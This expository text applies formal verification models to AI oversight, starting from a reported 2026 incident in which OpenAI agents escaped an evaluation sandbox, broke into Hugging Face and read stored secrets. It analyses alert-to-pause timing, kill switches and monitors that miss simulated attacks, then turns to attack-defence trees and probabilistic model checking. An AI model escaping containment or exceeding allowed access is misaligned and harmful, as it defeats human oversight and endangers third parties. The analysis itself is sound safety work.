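In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the monitoring the company set up afterwards. Detectors and AI reviewers watch the agents' reasoning and actions, and the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of either flagging a concern. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security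 boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The company expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the 30 minutes start when the responders are paged and that the rule covers only the most severe alerts. The responders have to pause the agent even if they are still unsure when the time runs out.

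The rule got more attention in September, after OpenAI answered questions from members of Congress. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI is building ‘automated shutdown’ capabilities for AI tools*, the company said in its letter that its engineers were developing ways to shut systems down automatically. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) noted that the process still relied on people.

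To model the rule, we start with a genuine alert that the responders do not dismiss by mistake. There is one live state, Open, and two end states, Paused and Harm. We invented the models' durations, probabilities and costs for illustration, except where we name a source.

### Which event can come first

The LTS has two moves, from Open to Paused and from Open to Harm. Either can come first, so harm is reachable.

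That result is minor, but the graph helps find missing moves. Responders can dismiss a genuine alert, which requires a state Cleared with its own move to Harm. In a letter to OpenAI, Congressman Greg Casar (2026) wrote that the company's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July, and that evaluations continued both times. The page may also go unanswered, which requires a loop at Open. Without an automatic stop, the procedure might then never end in a decision.

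The model may need a transition to Harm even from Paused. In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that can stop any research job. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains that a stopped job gets no further output from the AI model, but the underlying process may keep running. A program the agent had already started could therefore still do damage.

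A timed automaton needs one clock, $x$, which starts when the page goes out. The location Open has the invariant $x\le30$, so the pause comes within 30 minutes, and the transition to Harm has the guard $x\ge45$. No value of $x$ satisfies both conditions, so Harm is unreachable, and the margin is 15 minutes.

This result depends on when the 45 minutes begin. If they run from the agent's first dangerous action instead of the page, the model also has to include the time before the page:

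| Step | Longest time | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Next check of the agent's activity | 30 minutes | planned |
| Alert once the monitoring finds something | 30 minutes | goal |
| Review by the responders | 30 minutes | expected of staff |
| Stop after the instruction | 35 seconds | technical maximum |

The interval between checks comes from NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, which reports that OpenAI has so far checked its most advanced training runs mainly at the end of each agent turn. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* gives the 35-second figure for Control Room. If the steps happen one after another, they take up to 90 minutes and 35 seconds, twice as long as the harm needs. Harm is then reachable again, even though the responders are as fast as before.

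The limits also differ in firmness. The 35-second limit comes from how the software stores permissions, and Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, adds that the system refuses all requests if it fails. The half-hour limit for the review is an instruction to staff. Writing both as invariants would make them equally certain in the automaton. As with the legal deadlines for incident reports, it is safer to let the review run late in the model and see what becomes possible.

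### Two random waits

In a CTMC, both waits are exponential. With a mean of 30 minutes for the pause and 45 for the harm, the harm comes first with probability

$$\frac{1/45}{1/45+1/30}=0.4.$$

The automaton and the chain contain the same two numbers, but 30 minutes is the longest possible wait for a pause in the automaton and the average wait in the chain. An exponential wait exceeds its average 37% of the time, so the responders in the chain break OpenAI's rule that often. For them to pause within 30 minutes 95% of the time, the average wait has to be about 10 minutes, which cuts the probability of harm from 40% to 18%.

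Now suppose that an automatic system always pauses the agent at exactly 30 minutes, while the wait for harm stays exponential. The probability of harm is

$$1-e^{-30/45}=1-e^{-2/3}\approx0.487.$$

A pause that always comes exactly at the deadline does worse than a random pause with the same average delay. Half of the random pauses come within 21 minutes, and because the time to harm is exponential, harm can occur from the first minute. The early pauses therefore prevent more harm than the late ones allow. Since the rule lets responders pause before the deadline, 0.487 is the highest probability of harm if they always obey it and the time to harm is exponential with a mean of 45 minutes.

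The opposite change, which fixes the harm at 45 minutes and leaves the pause exponential, helps a great deal:

| | Pause exponential, mean 30 | Pause at exactly 30 |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm exponential, mean 45** | 40% | 48.7% |
| **Harm at exactly 45** | 22.3% | 0% |

### Building a wait out of stages

Few real waits look exponential. Responders must read the alert, check the logs and reach someone with authority, so a pause within seconds is unlikely. A modeller can still represent this in a CTMC by dividing the wait into stages.

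A *phase-type distribution* is the distribution of the time that a CTMC takes to reach an absorbing state. Let $T$ be the rate matrix without the row and column of the absorbing state, and let the row vector $\alpha$ hold the probabilities of starting in each of the other states. Then

$$P(\text{wait}>t)=\alpha\,e^{Tt}\,\mathbf 1,$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. The exponential distribution is the case with a single stage. With enough stages, a phase-type distribution can approximate any distribution of waiting times as closely as one likes.

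The simplest way to make a wait more regular is to put $n$ equal exponential stages in a row, which gives an *Erlang distribution*. The average wait stays the same, but the standard deviation falls from the average to the average divided by $\sqrt n$. The stages, which need not match real steps, put elapsed time into the state, since an alert with nine of its ten stages complete is probably close to a pause.

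Let the pause have ten stages of 3 minutes each and the harm ten stages of 4.5 minutes each, so the means are still 30 and 45. Whichever stages the two processes have reached, the next one to finish belongs to the harm with probability 0.4 and to the pause with probability 0.6. The race is therefore a contest to be first to ten. The harm wins if at least ten of the first 19 completed stages are its own:

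$$\sum_{k=10}^{19}\binom{19}{k}\,0.4^k\,0.6^{19-k}\approx0.186.$$

The price is a larger model. Each process can have completed anything from zero to nine stages, which makes 100 live states instead of one. More stages bring the result closer to that of the timed automaton:

| Stages for each wait | Live states | Harm comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40.0% |
| 2 | 4 | 35.2% |
| 5 | 25 | 26.7% |
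| 10 | 100 | 18.6% |
| 20 | 400 | 10.2% |
| 50 | 2,500 | 2.2% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.2% |

The probability approaches zero but never reaches it, because every stage can be arbitrarily short or long. Adding stages doesn't enforce the rule either. It concentrates the pauses around 30 minutes, but with ten stages 46% of them still come late. As the number of stages grows without bound, the time to the pause approaches exactly 30 minutes and the time to the harm exactly 45. The timed automaton covers this case and many others with a single clock, including a pause after five minutes and a harm after five hours.

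Stages can also model waits that vary more than an exponential one. Suppose that nine reviews in ten take 10 minutes on average, while the tenth takes an average of 210 because the page reaches someone who is asleep or has no authority to stop the run. The overall average is again 30 minutes, and two alternative stages are enough to model it. If the time to harm is exponential with a mean of 45 minutes, the probability of harm is now 25%, and the slow tenth of the reviews accounts for a third of that. The risk can therefore differ considerably for the same average response time of 30 minutes, even if nothing else changes.

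### Another round of inquiry, or a pause

The MDP adds a decision for the responders and the possibility that the alert is false. While the alert is open, they can either pause or carry out another round of inquiry. Pausing has a cost of 1 and ends the episode. Another round of inquiry clears the alert with probability 0.5, leads to harm at a cost of 100 with probability $h$, and otherwise leaves the alert open.

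If the responders inquire once more and then pause, the expected cost is $100h+(0.5-h)$. This is less than 1 when

$$h<\frac{0.5}{99}\approx0.5\%.$$

The cost of inquiring for as long as the alert stays open is $100h/(0.5+h)$, which is below 1 under the same condition. The best policy is therefore never to pause when $h$ is below the threshold and to pause at once when it is above. A time limit on inquiring, such as OpenAI's 30 minutes, is never better than both of these options, because Open is the same state after ten failed rounds as after none.

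In practice, an alert that survives an inquiry is more likely to be genuine. Suppose nine alerts in ten are false and a round clears five ninths of the false ones, so the overall chance of clearing an alert is still 0.5. A genuine alert leads to harm in 3% of rounds, so $h$ starts at 0.3% and the inquiry is worthwhile. If the first round doesn't clear the alert, the probability that it is genuine rises from 10% to 19.5%. A second round would have a 45% chance of clearing it, which lowers the threshold to 0.45%. Since $h$ has risen to 0.59%, above the threshold, the responders should now pause.

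If a round of inquiry lasts 30 minutes, OpenAI's rule amounts to one round followed by a pause. Its expected cost is 0.80, compared with 1 for pausing immediately and 10 for never pausing (assuming a genuine alert always ends in harm if nobody intervenes). So a time limit can be the best policy, provided the state includes what the responders have learned from earlier rounds.

The timing of the harm determines whether a 30-minute round is short enough. If harm never comes before 45 minutes, as in the automaton, the first half-hour of inquiry carries no risk and is always worthwhile. With exponential harm and one genuine alert in ten, $h$ for a 30-minute round is 4.9%, nearly ten times the threshold, and only rounds shorter than about 2.3 minutes would be worth the risk.

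The threshold is also sensitive to how much worse harm is than a pause. If harm is 10,000 times as bad, $h$ must be below 0.005%. A pause may stop one evaluation or hold up a company's main product. After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

### Why the answers differ

| Model | Answer | What the answer rests on |
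|---|---|---|
| LTS | harm can come first | both moves exist |
| Timed automaton | harm cannot come first | pause within 30 minutes, harm after at least 45, both counted from the page |
| CTMC, one stage each | 40% | both waits are memoryless |
| Pause at exactly 30 minutes, exponential harm | 48.7% | harm can strike from the first minute |
| CTMC, ten stages each | 18.6% | both waits vary by about a third of their average |
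| MDP | inquire only if $h$ is below 0.5% | the two costs, and a failed inquiry teaches nothing |

These results are consistent with one another because each model describes the situation differently. The most important assumption is whether an agent can do serious harm in the first half-hour after the page. The timed automaton rules this out, while the exponential model gives it a probability of almost one half. The answer depends on the agent and the systems it can reach, so measuring the responders cannot settle it.

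The models also differ on which changes would reduce the risk. In the automaton, faster responders make no difference because the risk is already zero. If the time to harm is exponentially distributed, every minute of delay adds risk, so cutting the fixed pause from 30 minutes to 10 would lower the probability of harm from 48.7% to 19.9%.

### What is known about response times

On 19 July, before the rule existed, a monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. According to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report on the incident, responders began to stop the runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. By 14:43, 160 minutes after the alert, agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys. A pause within half an hour of the alert would have come more than two hours earlier.

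The response was much faster in a later case, when a model reached the live internet during training in September. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. These times run only to the start of the review, whereas the race in the models lasts until somebody stops the agent.

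OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity of the July incident with its new monitors, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. If harm takes 30 hours on average, it still has a 1.7% chance of happening in the half-hour after the alert under an exponential model, while in the automaton harm cannot happen that soon.

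Neither case shows that harm always takes at least 45 minutes. More capable agents may work faster, and later agents may find tools that earlier ones left behind. The answer also depends on what counts as harm. In the replay and in the September case, the agents had already escaped their isolated environment when the alert came, so if the escape itself is the harm, no response to the alert can prevent it.

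A modeller could learn how regular the responses are by timing a few dozen unannounced drills from page to pause. If the standard deviation is about equal to the average, a single exponential stage may be enough. Otherwise, dividing the average by the standard deviation and squaring the result gives a rough number of stages. For example, an average of 12 minutes and a standard deviation of 6 suggest four stages. The drills should include nights and holidays, because a few very slow responses can account for much of the risk.

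No number of drills can prove that a hard limit will always hold. If responders pause the agent within 30 minutes in all of 60 drills, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that they fail less than about 5% of the time. A stronger guarantee requires a mechanism that stops the agent when the time is up, whether or not anyone answers. OpenAI's August report lists such a mechanism as work in progress, and since November OpenAI's monitoring systems have been able to send stop instructions to Control Room themselves.

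The MDP needs different evidence, especially how often inquiries clear an alert and how often the cleared alerts were genuine. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how often it has used Control Room to end a job or how many false alerts led to an intervention.

All of the models assume a single alert and a team ready to deal with it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, of which people review about 50. Giving each flag half an hour would take about 300 teams working around the clock, so a company has to reserve this treatment for a few alerts. If several severe alerts arrive together, some have to wait, and their review times depend on how many others are ahead of them. A modeller can include this by adding the number of waiting alerts to the state.

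The models also begin with an alert, and some attacks may not cause one. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a test in which Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks designed for the test. The monitoring missed 20 of them every time. If half of all real attacks went unnoticed and every one of those ended in harm, the overall probability of harm would rise from the ten-stage model's 18.6% to 59%. The timed automaton would still correctly show that no attack that causes an alert succeeds, but the overall probability of harm would be 50%, however fast the responders were.

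## Models that combine chance, clocks and continuous change

The timed automaton for the alert procedure had a hard limit on the review, but could not include the chance that the monitoring misses an attack. A *probabilistic timed automaton* (PTA) can represent both. It has the clocks, guards and invariants of a timed automaton, but the location each move leads to is chosen at random, with fixed probabilities. As in an MDP, the model does not fix which move is made. It also does not fix exactly when the move happens. *Model Checking for Probabilistic Timed Automata*, by Norman, Parker and Sproston, gives the example of computing the highest probability that an airbag fails to deploy within 0.02 seconds.

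A PTA also gives a more useful answer about the pause agreement. If any number of inspections in a row can miss a secret programme, the timed automaton shows only that Breakout is reachable, whatever the schedule. Suppose now that each inspection misses the programme with probability 20%, independently of the others (an invented figure). A breakout still takes at least six months, and analysis and response take up to a month each. The highest probability of a breakout, over all possible timings, is then:

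| Longest gap between inspections | Inspections in time to stop a breakout | Highest probability of a breakout |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 | 20% |
| 1.5 months | 2 | 4% |
| 1 month | 3 | 0.8% |

With a three-month gap, the second inspection may not come until month six, when the programme can already break out, so the first may be the only chance to catch it in time.

A *priced timed automaton* adds costs instead of probabilities. Each location has a price per unit of time, each move has a price, and the cost of a run is the sum. Guards and invariants can't refer to this running total, so the cost never affects what the system can do. The usual problem is to find the run that reaches a goal at the lowest cost.

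### Computing with chance and clocks

Norman and colleagues report that model checking for PTAs is EXPTIME-complete, even with only two clocks. This means that no algorithm can check every PTA in polynomial time. Whether the same is true of ordinary timed automata is still unknown. For PTAs with a single clock, some restricted kinds of property take only polynomial time to check.

The simplest practical method, *digital clocks*, lets time advance only in whole units, which turns the PTA into a finite MDP. The answers for the start state remain exact if the conditions use only "at most" and "at least" and never compare two clocks. The pause agreement meets both requirements. With three-month inspections, it has at most 40 combinations of clock readings per location if the unit is a month, and 16,744 if the unit is a day. Of the three practical methods that Norman and colleagues compare, only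 digital clocks could compute expected costs, but the method slows down when a model has many clocks or compares them with large numbers.

Another method merges states and treats the merged model as a game. One player decides which of the merged states the system is in, and the other makes the choices the model leaves open. If both try to raise the probability of a breakout, the result is an upper bound on the true maximum. If the first player tries to lower it instead, the result is a lower bound. The program then splits the merged states further until the two bounds meet. The third method searches backwards from the target, as in an LTS, but with zones instead of single states.

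Adding prices to a PTA can make some questions undecidable. Norman and colleagues cite a proof that no algorithm can always compute the highest probability of reaching a target within a budget. Expected costs are still computable, but the chance of success within the budget is a more natural measure for an attacker with limited money.

### Attack-defence trees

Security analysts asked about cost, time and chance long before they used automata. In 1999 Bruce Schneier introduced *attack trees*, which break an attacker's goal into smaller goals joined by AND and OR, much as a fault tree breaks an accident into its causes. An *attack-defence tree* adds the defender's countermeasures and the attacker's ways around them.

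Such a tree is a formula that states which combinations of steps amount to success. It leaves out who acts when. Gadyatskaya, Hansen and colleagues, in *Modelling Attack-defense Trees Using Timed Automata*, therefore keep the formula as the attacker's goal and put the behaviour into separate automata. Jensen, Larsen and colleagues (2017), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Attack Defense Trees using Stochastic Timed Automata*, extend this translation with costs that grow with time. Their model has three parts:

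- The defender picks a set of defences at the start and then does nothing more.
- The attacker picks a step and spends a random time on it, within limits given for that step.
- The environment decides at random whether the step succeeds.

A failed step can be tried again. The run ends in success when the completed steps make the formula true.

Their case study concerns an attacker who wants to swap the electronic tags on goods in a shop. The tree contains eight possible steps, each with a success probability between 50% and 80% per attempt. The attacker has a budget and tends to choose steps that use little of it. Jensen and colleagues simulated the model for several time limits, in abstract units of time and cost:

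| Time limit | Chance of success | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 35 |
| 50 | 52% | 143 |
| 100 | 84% | 222 |
| 200 | 95% | 193 |
| 400 | 95% | 233 |

The drop in average cost from 222 to 193 must be sampling error, because a later limit can only add to the cost of a run. Each of these averages came from 500 runs, and the error is even larger with 30. Jensen and colleagues also compared attackers with different preferences, set by giving each step a weight. An attacker whose weights were all 1 had an average cost of 229, and one whose weights were all 1,500 had an average cost of 208. Only the ratios between weights matter, so these attackers are identical and the difference is also sampling error. An attacker with a strong preference for threats really did have a lower average cost, at 120.

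A statistical search for the cheapest attacker covered 256 combinations of weights. It ruled out 64 and could not distinguish among the other 192.

Simulation also requires a rule for every choice. The 84% success rate is for one kind of attacker against a defender who picks defences at random, and a cleverer attacker might do better. This use of simulation is called statistical model checking. Arcile and André note that it avoids exploring all the states but is not exhaustive.

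### The best attack and the best defence

In *Quantitative Verification and Synthesis of Attack-Defence Scenarios*, Aslanyan, Nielson and Parker instead turn the tree into a game between attacker and defender. The game has no clocks, only phases in a fixed order. In each phase the defender chooses defences, the attacker sees them and chooses steps, and chance decides what succeeds. A model checker can compute the best strategy for either side against every strategy of the other.

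In the main example, an intruder has to get onto a warehouse's premises, then into the building, and then past the cameras. The game has 1,072 states, and the intruder's highest chance of success is 41%. We can reproduce this figure from the probabilities in the tree. If the defender uses every defence and the intruder tries every option, the three phases succeed with probabilities of 82%, 66% and 76%, which multiply to 41%.

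The same probabilities show how much each defence contributes. The intruder would succeed 68% of the time with no defences, 54% if only the cameras were missing, 50% if only the door sensors were missing, and 43% if only the barbed wire was missing. The defences are free in this example, so using all of them is trivially best, but a real defender would also need to know their prices.

The intruder pays for each step. An intruder who tries every option, but gives up after a failed phase, pays 478 on average. One who tries a single well-chosen option in each phase pays 107 on average and succeeds 17% of the time. Aslanyan and colleagues compute the whole curve of trade-offs between cost and chance of success, which a defender can use to judge what kind of intruder is worth preparing for.

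Priced timed automata are enough to find the cheapest attack when the model has no probabilities. *Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis via Priced Timed Automata* describes how a model checker finds the optimal attack paths exactly. *Parametric analyses of attack-fault trees* (André, Lime and colleagues, 2019) shows how to leave unknown prices as symbols and compute the conditions under which an attack succeeds. In one example, a route into a household device costs \$180 plus an unknown amount and takes 11.5 hours. Another costs \$232 and takes at least as long, so the first is cheaper whenever the unknown amount is below \$52. Analyses of this kind took between one and nine seconds. The problem is undecidable for parametric timed automata in general, but the program always finishes here because trees have no loops.

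The game omits deadlines, the simulation omits an optimal attacker, and the priced automata omit the probability of failure. Arcile and André compare nine lines of work that translate such trees into timed automata, and none of them supports both probabilities and unknown parameters.

### Why continuous change is harder

A clock always runs at the same speed, so it can't represent a tank that drains faster when demand is high. *Hybrid automata* can, because their variables follow differential equations that differ from one location to the next. But reachability is undecidable for hybrid automata in general, even if every variable changes at a constant speed in each location.

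The proof uses programs that can only add one to a counter, subtract one from it and test whether it is zero. Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that two such counters are enough to imitate any computer, so no algorithm can decide, for every program of this kind, whether it will ever stop.

A hybrid automaton can run these programs by storing the count $n$ as a level of $2^{-n}$. To add one, it halves the level by letting the level $x$ fall at speed 2 while another variable $y$ rises from zero at speed 1. When $x$ reaches zero, $y$ holds half of the old level. To subtract one, it doubles the level by letting $x$ fall at speed 1 while $y$ rises from zero at speed 2. The count is zero exactly when the level is 1. If the automaton enters a location called "stopped" when the program stops, an algorithm for reachability would also decide whether the program stops, and no algorithm can decide that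 for all such programs.

Ordinary clocks can't do this because they all run at the same speed. No real tank could do it either, because its level would have to be exact to any number of decimal places. The proof rules out a method that works for every hybrid model, but it may still be possible to prove an answer for a particular model.

### ARIA's choice

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has nevertheless chosen a formalism this rich for its Safeguarded AI programme. Under the plan in *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), an AI system may control something like an electricity grid only after a "gatekeeper" proves an upper limit on the probability that the system's actions cause serious harm. The proof needs a mathematical model of the grid and its surroundings, which AI systems would help to write and human experts would audit.

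Dalrymple argues that current tests give little assurance. An evaluation tries a finite set of prompts, so users may still find problems with other prompts even if the evaluation finds none. A proof could cover an infinite family of starting conditions.

The programme is investing in *stochastic dynamic coloured Petri nets* (SDCPNs). A plain Petri net consists of *places*, which hold tokens, and *transitions*, which remove tokens from some places and add tokens to others. The position of all the tokens is the state. In an SDCPN, tokens also carry data (their "colour"), transitions happen after random delays, and the data can change continuously while a token stays in a place:

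$$dx=f(x)\,dt+\sigma(x)\,dB.$$

Here $f$ is the predictable rate of change, $dB$ is random noise and $\sigma$ sets its strength. Mariken Everdij and Henk Blom developed these nets at the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory in the early 2000s to estimate the risk of mid-air collisions, which are too rare to observe in tests and involve many aircraft, pilots and automatic systems at once.

### A gas tank, one feature at a time

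HASH, which develops modelling software for the programme, has written a guide to the formalism that builds a model of a gas supplier step by step. The supplier has to keep a customer's tank of liquid nitrogen from running dry or overfilling. The tank can hold 54 units and starts with 42. The customer uses some of the nitrogen, and some boils off.

In the plain net, the supplier orders a load of 12 units whenever the level falls to 15. In a variant, the supplier orders after the customer has drawn eight units, regardless of how much has boiled off. If enough boils off, the tank empties before the customer has drawn eight units, so no order ever goes out and the system deadlocks. A program that lists every reachable state finds this deadlock and can also prove that liquid and free space always add up to 54.

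The list of states doesn't show how likely the deadlock is. With the rates in the next version of the model, the customer draws five units for each one that boils off. The tank then loses 9.6 units per order on average and receives 12, so the deadlock would usually take a long time to occur. If the customer draws less than twice what boils off, the tank loses more than 12 units per order on average and the deadlock will occur much sooner.

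Adding rates makes it possible to compute how often the tank runs dry. The model now has a second customer, served by the same tanker. Suppose the tanker has just left for the second customer when the first customer's level falls to the reorder point of 16 units. The tanker needs an average of nine hours to get there, four to return and six to reach the first customer. If these times are exponentially distributed, the first customer's tank has about a 51% chance of running dry before the delivery. If each leg took exactly its average time, the chance would be 73%.

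That difference matters because exponentially distributed journey times are unrealistic. If journeys took six hours on average, about one in 25 would take less than 15 minutes. As long as all the waits are exponential and the number of tokens is limited, the model is still a CTMC, and the exact methods for Markov chains work. However, a stockout frequency is valid only for the chosen rates, whereas the plain net covered every possible order of events without needing any rates.

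Tokens carry data that distinguishes one product from another. A third customer now needs oxygen, and a guard allows only a tanker with the right gas to go. If the only free tanker carries oxygen, an order for nitrogen has to wait. The analyst can ask whether the mix of tankers matters more than their number. According to HASH, converting one of the three tankers from nitrogen to oxygen can eliminate the oxygen stockouts. There are more states than before, but a program can still list them all because the data has only a few possible values at this stage.

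Differential equations let the model represent the tank's level and pressure as real numbers. Gas that boils off raises the pressure until a valve opens and releases some, and pressure builds faster in a fuller tank. The supplier can now weigh the cost of stockouts against the cost of lost gas. Journeys also become more realistic. When the tanker leaves, the model draws a travel time from a distribution that peaks near the usual duration and has a long tail for delays, then counts that time down to zero.

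This version has infinitely many states, so a program can't list them all. HASH describes extending the formal guarantees to such models as an open research problem. That leaves simulation for answering questions about the whole model.

The gas model does not use the whole formalism, because its equations contain no noise. A model of a truck fleet in the same guide includes noise as randomly varying road conditions, which change how fast the brakes, engine and tyres wear out.

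### Simulating rare disasters

Ordinary simulation is a poor way to measure very small probabilities. If a million runs produce no disaster, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the probability of disaster in the model is below about three in a million. Estimating a probability of $10^{-9}$ with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 billion runs.

*Importance sampling* makes the disaster more common in the simulation and corrects for this afterwards. Suppose a disaster happens only if three independent safeguards all fail, each with probability 1 in 1,000. In the simulation, each safeguard fails half the time instead. All three then fail in one run out of eight, and each of these runs counts with a weight of

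$$\left(\frac{0.001}{0.5}\right)^3=8\times10^{-9}.$$

The average is $10^{-9}$, as it should be, and about 700 runs are enough for a standard error of 10%.

Another method, *interacting particle systems*, runs many copies of the model at once, repeatedly discarding those that stay safe and duplicating those that have moved closer to disaster. If the path to disaster has nine stages and one copy in ten completes each, about 73,000 short runs give the same accuracy under ideal conditions. The method relies on the Markov property because a duplicate continues from the present state alone.

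Both methods make the estimate precise, but they don't correct errors in the model. If the model leaves out a single fault that has a probability of one in a million and can disable all three safeguards, the true risk is about 1,000 times the estimate, and extra runs can't reveal the fault. Importance sampling can also miss a danger that is in the model. If the analyst speeds up the failure of the safeguards but not a more likely route to the same disaster, the runs may never take that route, and the estimate will look precise but be far too low.

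A simulation also starts from particular conditions, with particular behaviour for everyone involved. Dalrymple's objection to evaluations applies here too, because a finite set of runs provides little evidence about conditions that nobody simulated. Simulation alone therefore can't provide the guarantee the programme seeks. However, Dalrymple broadened the 2024 plan to include methods whose estimates become correct only as computation grows without limit, provided they also use adversarial training.

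### One language or several

The best argument for modelling the physical process, the controller and chance together is that failures often come from their interactions. The rule of ordering after eight units and the evaporation from the tank each look harmless when modelled separately, and the deadlock appears only when both are in the same model. Dalrymple also wants models from different fields to connect, since a lockdown in an epidemic, for example, changes the demand for electricity. A shared language would make this easier and give auditors one set of rules to learn. HASH adds that every random element in an SDCPN is an explicit part of the model, whereas in a conventional simulator the random elements may be scattered through the code.

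A result proved in a simple model can also be false of the real system. In the plain gas net, the valve opens only when the tank is full, and a search proves that it never opens under the rule of ordering at 15 units. The proof is correct for the net, but the net leaves out pressure. In the real tank, pressure builds up as the liquid warms, and the valve has to open well before the tank is full.

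However, the search found the deadlock, the guide's clearest example of a design error, in the plain net, without needing any of the later features. That search no longer works once the model includes differential equations. Levesque and Brachman's trade-off between expressiveness and tractability applies to the whole model, even if only one part needs the extra features.

A model written in a rich language can still be incorrect. The truck model, for example, represents EU Regulation 561 as a limit of nine hours of continuous driving followed by eleven hours of rest, but omits the 45-minute break that drivers must take after four and a half hours of driving.

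In the version that HASH describes, SDCPNs also seem to lack the open choices found in simpler formalisms such as LTSs and MDPs, because every possible transition gets a random delay. Dalrymple's plan calls for a language that covers both probabilities and uncertainty that nobody can quantify. An attacker's unknown habits are an example of such uncertainty, and a modeller using an SDCPN would have to assume how the attacker behaves.

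A compromise is to write one rich model and check simpler versions of its parts. As with merged states in an LTS, a proof of safety carries over if the simpler version allows everything the rich model can do. The plain gas net does not, because it has no move that opens the valve before the tank is full. Adding a move that can open the valve at any level would fix this, provided that the net's other moves also cover everything the tank can do. The net could then no longer be used to prove that gas never escapes, but any safety property that could still be proved would also hold in the model with pressure.

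## What the tools can solve and how many numbers a model needs

A program found the gas supplier's deadlock because it could list every state of the plain net. QComp, the competition between verification programs, tests such methods on larger models. In its first edition, in 2019, nine tools attempted 100 problems, each consisting of a model, fixed values for its parameters and one property to compute. The organisers chose the problems from the participants' wish lists, so every tool faced some problems that suited it and some proposed by rivals. Of the problems, 18 used DTMCs, 18 CTMCs, 36 MDPs, 20 Markov automata and 8 probabilistic timed automata. Hahn and colleagues report that each tool had 30 minutes per problem on a desktop computer with 12 gigabytes of memory, and that an answer counted as correct if it was within 0.1% of a reference value.

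The problems came from a public collection described in *The Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set* by Hartmanns, Klauck and colleagues. It had 72 models at the time, mostly of communication protocols, unreliable equipment, planning problems and the like. Only five were about security or privacy, the field closest to AI risk. Most of the models come in several sizes. Of the 384 versions with a recorded size, 135 have at most 10,000 states and 28 have more than 10 million. A finite version of Gan's pacing model would have 30,000 states, an ordinary size for this collection.

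All four general-purpose model checkers could read 43 of the 100 problems. With default settings, PRISM solved 39 of these, Storm 37, mcsta 31 and ePMC 28. Storm solved all 43 when its developers chose the settings for each problem. In the 2020 edition, which used the same problems and computer, Storm selected its settings automatically and solved 86 of the 100 problems to the same precision.

### Stopping too early

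Most of these programs use value iteration and stop when a round hardly changes the value. In the example of the agent's network access, this rule left the answer only slightly too low. But Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues warn in *On Correctness, Precision, and Performance in Quantitative Verification*, the report on the 2020 edition, that the rule does not guarantee accuracy.

Value iteration can stop well before it reaches the correct probability. For example, an agent that runs for months might have a one-in-a-million chance of committing a violation at each step, and the same chance of finishing without one. The two endings are equally likely, so the probability of an eventual violation is 1/2. Value iteration starts with an estimate of 0 and adds at most a millionth per round. By default, PRISM stops when a round changes the estimate by no more than a millionth of its value. In this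 example, it stops after about 550,000 rounds, when the estimate is only 1/3.

A program that first simplifies loops from a state to itself would avoid this error, but larger loops can cause the same problem. Models of rare disasters are especially prone to it because tiny probabilities per step lead to tiny changes per round.

*Interval iteration* adds a second calculation that starts at 1 and works downwards. The right answer always lies between the two values, and the program stops only when they are close together. When ordinary value iteration stopped, the two values would be 1/3 and 2/3, so the user could see that the answer was still uncertain. Narrowing the gap to a millionth of the answer's size takes about 7.3 million rounds of two calculations each, about 26 times the work of ordinary value iteration. Newer methods give the same kind of guarantee faster.

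In the 2020 competition's track for answers with a guaranteed relative error of at most one in a million, Storm solved 42 of the 43 problems in PRISM's language, PRISM solved 36 and mcsta 33, and none of them gave a wrong answer. In the track that required results to be exact except for rounding, which the organisers checked to about 14 digits, Storm solved 45 of 67 problems and gave 3 wrong answers, while mcsta solved 44 and gave 9 wrong answers. The tracks cover different subsets of problems, so the comparison is rough, but a good tool seems able to solve nearly all problems with six guaranteed digits and only about two thirds when the results must be nearly exact.

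The guarantee is useful even though nobody knows the inputs of an AI scenario to six digits, because without it even the first digit of the result can be wrong.

Simulation, by contrast, works better when an approximate answer is enough. The simulator modes solved 27 of the 36 Markov chain problems when the answer only had to be within 5% with 95% confidence, and they solved more than 20 of those in a few seconds each. They solved 19 when the tolerance was 0.1%.

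### Which formalisms have good tools

| Formalism | State of the tools |
|---|---|
| LTS | mature, with a yearly contest of their own |
| DTMC, CTMC, MDP | mature, with several general-purpose tools |
| Timed automaton | established tools such as UPPAAL, outside QComp |
| CTMDP | mostly through Markov automata, which few tools support |
| Probabilistic timed automaton | a few tools, often by conversion to an MDP |
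| POMDP, interval and parametric models | tools exist, but with few comparative tests |
| Stochastic timed and hybrid automata | few tools, which are hard to compare |

Hahn and colleagues left plain timed automata out of QComp because it compares how tools trade precision for time and memory, and a yes-or-no question offers fewer chances to do that. They excluded stochastic timed automata because fewer than two of the participating tools supported them.

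The June 2026 Model Checking Contest tested tools on models without probabilities. It posed 25,389 queries about 1,953 versions of 147 Petri nets, including questions about deadlocks and formulas in CTL and linear temporal logic (Dal Zilio, Hulin-Hubard and colleagues, 2026, *MCC 2026 results*).

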